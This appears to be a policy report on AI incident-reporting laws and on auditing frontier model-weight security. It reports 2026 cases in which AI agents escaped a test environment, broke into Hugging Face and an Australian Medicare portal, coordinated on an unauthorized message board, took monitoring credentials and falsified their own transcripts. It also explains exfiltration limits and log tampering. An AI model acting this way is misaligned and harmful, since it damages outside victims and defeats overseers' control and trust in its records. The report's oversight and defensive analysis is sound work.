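California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The center also accepts large developers' periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Members of the public can report incidents too.

A developer could use this channel to report a theft that has injured nobody, but the law does little to encourage it. The form has to require developers to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and such a theft doesn't qualify. The exemption from public-records requests covers reports "of a critical safety incident", so it might not protect a voluntary report about something else. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might apply, but a cautious company lawyer would probably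 advise against relying on them.

The first public figures are due by 1 January 2027, the deadline for the office to send the legislature an anonymized summary of the incidents it has reviewed. In August 2026, California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed the due date but no filing. A summary with no incidents involving weights could mean either that nobody stole any or that thefts caused no known injuries.

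The reporting duties in New York and Illinois have not started, so neither state has received a required report. New York's department has experience with breach reports from banks and insurers. Both states also require large developers to file the names of three contacts, so officials who hear about a theft from another source will know whom to call. The federal bill would give the Under Secretary, a post that does not yet exist, 180 days from enactment to set up a reporting system. Kodama and Chen note that the European AI Office runs an online tool for whistleblowers, which an employee could use to report a theft that the company had kept quiet.

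California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it reviews only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's and Illinois's annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029 respectively, can include recommendations to change any part of their acts, including the injury condition.

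## What do the incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure?

Unauthorized access can involve a hacker or an employee getting into an AI developer's systems, or the developer's AI agents getting into somebody else's, as happened repeatedly in 2026.

Legislators mostly had outside intruders in mind. Ordinary breach laws require the company that suffers a breach to report it. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's records, the hospital must notify its patients, but those laws don't require the developer to warn the hospital. The clauses on model weights in the frontier AI laws also concern access to the developer's own files. Only the clauses on loss of control and on models that deceive their developers apply to an agent that breaks out, and the states limited them to cases involving injuries or an increased risk of catastrophe.

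### Break-ins at the developers

No AI company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a current frontier model's weights. The closest confirmed case is still the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, in which the hacker took design details but no weights.

The lack of a publicly known model theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A developer may not notice that its model was copied, and may not have to report the theft if nobody is hurt. A thief who wants to use the model quietly has no reason to publish it.

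Events in July 2026 also give reason to doubt that a developer would notice a breach in time. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems and other companies' systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the alert that led to its response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. That is faster than the response to most breaches, but it is enough time to copy two terabytes of model weights at one gigabit per second.

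A developer can overlook a copy of its own model even when it is searching for copies. OpenAI said it had locked down the weights of the models involved by 23 July, but it then found one more version, which had seen little use, and shut it down on 29 July.

### Agents that broke into other systems

The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared an unauthorized message board and about 700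 of them joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when an Australian government site denied it access to some data. The agent then got into an old statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public statistics and internal files. OpenAI said it found no sign that the agent had seen patient records.

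In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April.

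The Medicare dates in the table are in Australian time. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Most of the dates come from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in order.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since that access began |
|---|---|---|
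| April | Earliest of the tests in which Anthropic's models breached outside organisations | – |
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team sees some of this around the same time | – |
| 19 June | OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | – |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents' activity; on-call staff let the test continue | – |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal software server | – |
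| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack | 5 days |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 days |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | 10 days |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare access by this date | 54 days |
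| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 days |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 days |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 days |

### Who noticed, and what they did

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and how the company contained it, reported it to law enforcement and told the public, all before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its own security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face went public.

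On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It linked the attack to the agents three days later, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them during its own response (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI would probably still have found the credentials, but it would have had less reason to suspect a serious attack.

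OpenAI had seen agents using the message board in May, and the June alert led responders to the board again. On 5 July they found the compromised server and took it offline. The next day OpenAI told the server software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The monitoring tools worked at least partly, but people did not pass on or act on what the tools detected.

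Most of that account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the company limited the outside investigators to 7 to 13 July, although Wijk and colleagues also looked at some events from late June. They spent six days on the premises, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the break-in on OpenAI's own network and the company's investigation process. They could therefore establish in detail what the agents did, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, partly through its lawyers, to check its key findings.

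The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of what they did. The changes were small and meant to fool the test's automated scorer, not human investigators. Still, a developer that relies on such records to decide whether it has something to report needs a second record that the agents cannot edit.

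First accounts can also be wrong. On 21 July OpenAI described the main model as "pre-release", but a week later it said the model was an internal prototype never intended for release. OpenAI also wrote that the agents were looking for the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Both corrections support letting companies amend their reports, as Illinois does.

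In the Medicare case, the victim does not seem to have noticed anything for almost three months. OpenAI discovered the access only because it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. That review would have missed it if the company had kept its records for just thirty days. Anthropic's head of safeguards told a parliamentary hearing that the company had similarly searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no such cases at Australian sites, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

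After OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare access, the company took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some of that work was surely necessary, but OpenAI had told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection. The Hugging Face attack was far more serious and already public, so OpenAI had more reason to hurry and nothing to gain from silence.

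The Australian government added nine more days of delay. OpenAI had sent its email at 2.42 a.m. to a public inbox for security tips, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff then needed until 15 September to confirm the flaw. A legal deadline would have shortened OpenAI's delay, but shortening the government's would also have required the law to name an office that reads urgent reports at night.

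OpenAI can evidently act faster. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told the October hearing that the company now monitors models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this let OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That is one case, and OpenAI was under intense pressure by then, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do when the pressure is lower.

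### Did any AI law require a report?

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier AI law in force at the time. Nobody was injured, so the attack on Hugging Face could have been reportable only under the law's clause on deception. The falsified transcripts give some basis for applying that clause. Its exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply, because this test was designed to measure hacking. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were deceiving a scorer, not its monitoring. A regulator would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the clause did apply, and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August.

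The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gave the company a stronger reason to report. An attack by a model on another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. That would have made the report due by 25 July. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took part in the attack, which weakens any objection OpenAI might make that the main model involved was a research model it had never put on the market. The European Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing the deadline, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

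The Medicare access was less likely to trigger either rule because the agent got around a government website's refusal, not OpenAI's own controls, and Australian ministers called the damage minor. Australia had no AI incident law, and companies there still decide for themselves whether to disclose such cases, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (2026). The same limits would apply to the Anthropic cases in California unless somebody was hurt or the models had deceived Anthropic itself.

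Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer filed a report, because California keeps reports confidential and the AI Office has no duty to publish those it receives. California's first annual summary should at least show whether the state received any reports.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have changed the result, because it covers any loss of control, with or without an injury. OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report the Hugging Face attack. The deadline could arguably have been 8 July, 72 hours after OpenAI found that someone had taken over its server and three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. But "loss of control" is vague, and a company could deny that it covers agents misbehaving on its own network. The deadline for reporting the Medicare access would have been in mid-August, before OpenAI's email of 10 September, but the report would have gone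 to an American official, who would then have had to tell the Australian government.

### The inquiries in Australia

The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation in September, and commissioned a rapid review by its own departments and security agencies. At the October hearing, Kwon called the company's response "not enough" and said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure.

On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would make companies report immediately when their models "go rogue". The published text is weaker and recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*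 (2026), which adds that the review's findings remain unpublished. There is not yet a reporting duty or a start date for one, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes. Ministers had hoped to introduce a bill before the end of 2026, but now plan to do so in 2027.

The plan includes a regulator that could test models and impose penalties, and possibly a new crime of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies that notify promptly should get some protection from penalties. Without that protection, a developer that reviews its old records and reports what it finds is worse off than one that never looks. The article also says federal police did not open an investigation into the Medicare access because nobody had formally reported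 a crime.

### The inquiries in the United States

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but that investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. A subpoena can obtain evidence that the outside investigators could not, such as the staff messages behind the decision of 27 June.

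METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, so the cases in the table are probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

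Singer, Bateman and colleagues conclude in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California still has to ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Democrats have signalled that when they take control of Congress in January, they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting. A new cross-party group of House members plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen and brief Congress, but it would depend on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies for information.

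## What would an auditor check in weights, security practices and access logs?

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to its agents' activity, but on-call staff let the test continue. An auditor who had checked only that the company owned such a tool would have found nothing wrong. To be useful, an auditor has to establish where the weights are and who can reach them, then test whether the safeguards worked all year and whether staff would recognise a theft. The auditor also needs to know roughly what good security looks like.

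### Yardsticks for weight security

RAND proposed five security levels for model weights in a 2024 study. Each level describes the most capable attackers a system could probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights; log which account opened them and when |
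| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Keep weights on servers only; control or search for stray copies; keep logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Use a few central storage sites; give staff interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limit outgoing data in hardware; protect logs in hardware; keep trying to get weights out |
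| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely; let nobody work on the system alone; maintain eight independent layers of defence |

RAND calls these levels rough benchmarks, not a compliance standard. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. An auditor who reports that a developer "meets SL4" is therefore giving an opinion, and officials can learn more from the list of measures the auditor tested than from the number.

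Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted more detailed rules for SL5. Their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds AI-specific guidance to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, so an auditor could test the requirements one by one. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first version mainly covers what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that SL5 is beyond private firms, partly because they would pay for protection that mostly benefits everyone else. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have adapted the five levels to research know-how and count 44 routes of attack on it.

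The EU Code lets signatories choose which attackers to defend against, so it has no numbered levels. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists the areas that signatories' measures include: general security, protection of unreleased weights, hardening of the interfaces that reach those weights, insider threats, and evidence that the defences work (security assurance). These areas make a good checklist, but a developer that names only weak attackers can cover all of them with little effort.

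Many technology companies also cite two general security credentials, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security, including how it identifies risks and chooses controls.

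Neither credential sets requirements for model weights or for which attackers a company must be able to stop. The company also decides which systems the assessment covers, so it could hold both credentials for its chatbot service while the weights are stored on a research cluster that no assessor examined. An auditor can reuse evidence from a Type 2 report, such as tests of how quickly departing employees lose access, after checking that the report covers the systems that hold the weights.

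### What developers claim

No leading developer appears to have publicly claimed a RAND level for its 2026 models. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, a member of the SL5 Task Force could only give a personal estimate of the level, because it is "not publicly stated anywhere". The task force's target date implies that nobody has reached SL5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024.

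The closest thing to a public claim is Anthropic's, which uses the company's own scale. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, said the company had deployed it under "ASL-3". The ASL-3 security standard states which attackers it is and isn't meant to stop. Developers write system cards about their own models, so this is Anthropic's account of its own security. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are levels on different scales, so the shared number does not make them equivalent.

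In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose ISO and SOC 2 credentials. They found little evidence that outside checks covered company-wide controls or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Outsiders currently have a self-assessment and some general certificates, but no published independent finding on how hard it would be to steal a leading model's weights.

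### Finding every copy and everyone who can reach it

An audit of weight security starts with a list of every copy. There are many, because training jobs save intermediate versions, several data centres may run the same model, and backups preserve old files. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies, as long as the company blocks copies that break its security rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, employees can no longer make extra copies for themselves. Some developers may not meet even SL2, since the speaker in *Security* says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

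The auditor should compare the developer's list with independent records, such as storage bills, backup schedules and scans for very large files. Auditors can find exact copies under other names by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes that software calculates from a file's contents. A compressed copy has a different fingerprint, so someone also has to identify the large files that match nothing on the list. Developers can miss versions of a model. In July, OpenAI found one more version several days after it said it had locked down the weights.

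The auditor then lists every person, service and AI agent that can reach each copy, including those with indirect access that a table of permissions doesn't show. The contractor's maintenance account from the earlier example, for instance, might be unable to open the weights file but able to reset the password of an account that can. The auditor has to follow such chains through password resets, stored credentials and the right to change software that reads the weights.

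RAND's example limits for SL3 are 100 people who can run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access falls to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor can avoid part of this dispute by asking for each person's current reason for access and the date the access expires.

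AI agents complicate the count because a researcher who runs a hundred agents with her own permissions still counts as one person, and the log may not show which agent opened a file. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person who started it. Agents can also gain access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's did in July. Thiergart and colleagues, like the EU Code, count a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems as an insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for it.

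### How a transfer limit buys time

Model weights are much larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can limit the rate of outgoing data enough to make copying the weights very slow while still letting the answers out. If a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, called parameters, stored in two bytes each, they take up 2 terabytes. Copying them out would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, compared with about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second.

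That difference could determine whether a company stops a theft. OpenAI took five and a half hours to respond to its July alert. In that time, a thief limited to 1 megabyte per second would get about 20 gigabytes, or 1% of the file.

But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND says models still perform decently when each number takes up only four bits, a quarter of the original size. Many models also consist of partly separate sections, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. The table shows how long each version would take to steal at 1 megabyte per second and under RAND's example limit for SL4, which lets data equal to 5% of the weights' size leave each year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 3 kilobytes per second.

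| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 megabyte per second | Time at 5% of the weights per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 20 years |
| Four-bit version | 500 gigabytes | 6 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 35 hours | 15 months |

RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth the size of the file. A limit that seems to allow plenty of time may therefore leave only a day and a half.

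The auditor also has to add up the limits on individual accounts. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to take out the four-bit version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months, unless the company also capped the total.

Tight transfer limits are difficult to apply to a model that serves the public. At about four bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabyte per second allows roughly 250,000 tokens each second, enough to send 50 to each of 5,000 people, but a popular chatbot needs far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the protected area, to save some capacity. Some experts RAND consulted called transfer limits extremely useful and compatible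 with normal work, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

To test a limit, the auditor can send harmless data out through each exit and measure the speed. The auditor should also check whether hardware enforces the limit or an administrator can change it in a settings menu. Exceptions must be accounted for too, because the SL5 draft requires transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical drives, and one drive can hold the whole model and bypass every network control.

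### Testing whether controls worked all year

Auditors test the design of a control separately from its operation. For example, a developer may have a rule that two people must approve every new copy of the weights. To test the design, the auditor checks that the storage system refuses a request with only one approval, and that nobody can approve their own request from a second account. To test the operation, the auditor picks copies from different months and looks for both approvals. The auditor should look especially closely at emergency overrides, because people under pressure use them to skip the rule.

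Gomez and colleagues use the American credit-reporting company Equifax to show why documents are not enough. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but in 2017 attackers breached it by exploiting known vulnerabilities that it had failed to fix.

Testing only at the start and end of the year can miss a long gap. If engineers silence an alarm on 3 March because it keeps interrupting a training run and switch it back on three weeks later, it will pass tests in January and December, but the contractor's copy on 9 March would have raised no alarm. The auditor therefore needs the history of changes to each important setting, including who made them. RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of all security software and frequently comparing it with what is running. An auditor can review every mismatch from the year and ask how long it lasted.

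If the developer withholds evidence, the auditor may be able to give only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the "reasonable assurance" an audit normally aims for. The report should say which controls this affects, because readers might otherwise assume that the auditor tested controls it had only read about.

### Making the access log trustworthy

Most of these tests depend on the access log. RAND's SL1 requires it to show only which account reached the weights and when. To investigate a theft, an auditor would also want to know:

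- which person, program or agent was using the account, and on which machine
- which file and version it reached, and whether it opened, copied or changed the file
- how much data moved, and where it went
- whether the system allowed or refused the request, and who had approved it

An auditor would check the access logs for refused requests, because an intruder often fails several times before succeeding. The machines' clocks also have to agree, or the auditor may put events in the wrong order.

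Administrators must not be able to edit the log. They are the insiders best placed to hide a theft, and an intruder who steals an administrator's password gains the same powers. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and some had falsified parts of their own records. From SL2 upwards, RAND calls for a system that accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones. At SL4, the log goes to a separate network through a device that physically carries data in only one direction, so nobody on the main network can alter it.

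Another safeguard is to link the entries with hashes. A hash is a digital fingerprint, also used to identify copied files. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, software calculates each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the entries before it.

In a toy version, the software turns each entry into a three-digit number. To get a new entry's fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new entry's number and keeps the last three digits. The first entry's fingerprint is its own number.

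| Entry | Event on 9 March | Entry's number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:50: backup service reads the weights file | 412 | – | 412 |
| 2 | 02:10: maintenance account copies the file to an outside machine | 905 | 7 × 412 + 905 = 3,789 | 789 |
| 3 | 07:30: training job opens the file | 268 | 7 × 789 + 268 = 5,791 | 791 |

Suppose the thief deletes entry 2. The training job's entry now directly follows the backup entry, so the auditor recalculates its fingerprint as 7 × 412 + 268 = 3,152, which gives 152. The fingerprint in the log is 791, so somebody has changed the record.

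A careful thief could replace 791 with 152, and the shortened log would look consistent. To catch this, the developer must regularly send the latest fingerprint to a place that its administrators do not control, such as the auditor's own system. If the auditor received 791 that morning, a log ending in 152 is evidence of tampering. The outside copy is also the only way to detect that a thief deleted just the last entry, because the remaining log, ending in 789, would still be valid.

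A three-digit fingerprint would match about one false log in a thousand by luck, so real systems use much longer ones. A standard method such as SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a false log that matches it. But if the developer sends out a fingerprint once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite anything recorded since the last one.

Hash chains expose changes to log entries, but not events that the system never recorded. The auditor can look for missing events by checking the log against separate records, such as the network equipment's count of outgoing data and the data centre's record of who enters. If the network sent 2 terabytes on 9 March and the access log accounts for only 50 gigabytes, the log is incomplete.

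The developer also has to keep the log long enough. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes important data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigates an incident. They suggest keeping records of flagged sessions for, say, 90 days. Ninety days is too short for an annual audit, and the suggestion doesn't cover sessions that nobody flagged.

### What a sample can and cannot find

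A log may contain a million entries, too many to check by hand, so auditors usually examine a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the company could leave out embarrassing entries.

Suppose 1% of the entries in an access log break the rules, perhaps because they lack a required approval. A single random check has a 99% chance of missing a violation, so the chance that 300 checks all miss one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If all 300 entries pass, the auditor can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% of the entries in the log break the rules.

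A sample of access logs with no violations is useful evidence about whether the approval system works. But if the sample only shows that fewer than 1% of events are violations, a log of a million events could still contain nearly 10,000 of them, any of which could be a theft.

If exactly one of the million events is a theft, a random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 950,000 events. If the thief took the file in 1,000 small pieces, the sample of 300 would have about a 26% chance of including at least one of them. But each piece might look like ordinary work, so the auditor could see it and still not recognise the theft.

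Sampling works better if the auditor first groups the log entries by risk. If only 2,000 of the million entries involve people and the rest come from routine software, a sample of 300 from those 2,000 has a 15% chance of including a single theft by a person. If the year contains just 40 authorised copies of the full weights, the auditor can check all of them.

Sampling is therefore a way to test systems, but catching a single theft requires a complete log and targeted queries that a computer runs over every entry. One query could list every account that read a weights file but doesn't belong to the training or serving systems. Others could find large transfers to unfamiliar addresses, copies without a matching approval, or hours with no log entries. The contractor's copy on 9 March would appear in the first query's results even if it were the only such event all year. The auditor would still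 need to ask about it, because a misdirected backup could look the same.

A query finds only what its author thought to look for. At SL4, RAND instead proposes that the company describe every kind of normal communication and have anything else raise an alert until somebody explains it. This can catch unfamiliar methods, but a research company's work changes constantly, so many of the alerts would be harmless. An auditor should check how staff handle them, because the system offers little protection if staff close hundreds a day without looking.

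### Staging a theft

The most direct way to test detection is to stage a theft. A testing team gets approval from a few executives and, without telling the staff who should respond, copies a harmless file as large as the weights out of the same storage system. RAND's SL3 calls for a skilled outside team that receives employee credentials so it can imitate an insider. At SL4, software inside the protected area continually tries to contact the internet, and specialists search for overlooked ways out. RAND also suggests planting fake weights that trigger an alarm when someone opens them, though many experts doubt this works.

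The auditor records when the copying began, when an alarm sounded, when a person understood it and when the transfer stopped. These times are most useful alongside the transfer limit, which determines how long it takes to copy the file out. A six-hour response is too slow if the whole file can leave in four and a half hours, but it leaves a wide margin if even a reduced copy takes 35 hours.

The exercise should continue into reporting. Staff decide whether the law requires a report, draft it and find the right recipient, but do not send it, so that no agency reacts to a false alarm. For a signatory of the EU Code, the theft alone starts the five-day limit. To test the American state rules, the auditor can send staff a message the next day saying that someone has used the stolen copy to injure a person. Staff should recognise that they now have 72 hours to report in New York and Illinois,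 and the auditor can check that the facts reach someone with authority to file. The auditor should also confirm that the contact details work, since OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours.

A second exercise could begin with an ambiguous sign, such as agents exchanging messages where they should not. OpenAI's staff saw that sign before the Hugging Face attack but had difficulty understanding what it meant. A staged theft of a huge file might not test whether staff can interpret such a sign.

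Staged tests cover only a few routes on a few days, and employees may become more alert once they know tests happen. The auditor can compare the results with how staff handled real alerts from the same year, including attacks the company blocked. Gomez and colleagues recommend examining such near misses to see how well the controls worked. If staff stopped the staged theft in twenty minutes but usually left real alerts unread until Monday, the real alerts are better evidence of how well the company responds.

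## How can auditors and regulators see secrets without leaking them?

To test how well a developer protects its model weights, an auditor has to learn where the copies are, who can reach them and how long staff take to notice a theft. A thief would want the same information. Gomez and colleagues write that in internal audits, access to logs, code and infrastructure allows better assurance but increases the security risk. Using the company's own employees as auditors exposes less information but raises more doubts about independence.

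Attackers have already targeted METR, an evaluator and one of the groups behind the Hugging Face investigation. In March 2026 somebody stole a METR API key, a code that lets software use a model. The thief used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May attackers probed METR's public servers and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. The key worked only with public models, but a stolen login to a developer's access logs would be far more serious, because those logs show which accounts can open the weights.

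An auditor can usually assess how well a developer protects its model weights without having access to them. The auditor can answer most questions by reviewing permissions and logs and by staging the theft of a harmless file. If the auditor is then breached, the thief learns about the developer's defences but still has to steal the model from the developer.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company. Depending on the level, an auditor may need to interview staff and examine the inside of models, training processes, records of computing use and management decisions.

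| Level | Access and method | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | An audit of limited length that relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how one system performs | The best current practice; recommended as a minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk as a whole | Recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
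| AAL-3 | Wide access to systems and processes, with fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks that would withstand deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

In the earlier example of the contractor's account, an AAL-1 auditor might examine the access log the developer supplies for one storage system. At AAL-2, the auditor could also question the storage engineers and compare the log with network records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out the possibility that managers had faked the log or hidden a whole storage cluster, which is much harder because it requires showing that nothing relevant is missing.

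The Illinois audit covers a company's practices broadly, as an AAL-2 audit would, but the auditor's limited access rights could keep the evidence at AAL-1. If auditors had to state the level they reached, readers could tell whether the evidence met AAL-1 or AAL-2.

### Limits on people, places and notes

The simplest protection is to keep the evidence in the developer's building. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk-assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. But auditors who work this way have to trust machines that the developer controls. The developer can see what they search for, and a dishonest developer could alter what they find.

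Anthropic also excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Leaving out the architecture matters little to an auditor who only wants to know who can copy the weights. It matters more to someone judging whether staff can still monitor a model's reasoning, which may depend on the design. For a security audit, excluding privileged information could be the bigger problem, because companies often investigate breaches through their lawyers, as OpenAI partly did after the Hugging Face attack.

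Both the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act let a developer bar the compliance auditor from taking notes or copying documents. An auditor can't compare 2,000 accounts with a list of approvals from memory, and without working papers the auditor has little evidence if the developer later disputes a finding. A safer compromise is to let the auditor take notes but keep them on the developer's premises, encrypted so that opening them requires both parties' keys. The auditor would take away only a hash of the file, which would expose any later change while revealing almost nothing about a long document.

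Under the federal bill, by contrast, an independent verification organization (IVO) must keep its full report and the supporting materials for at least five years. A developer could therefore hardly forbid the IVO from keeping any material, and the IVO's archive becomes another target for attackers.

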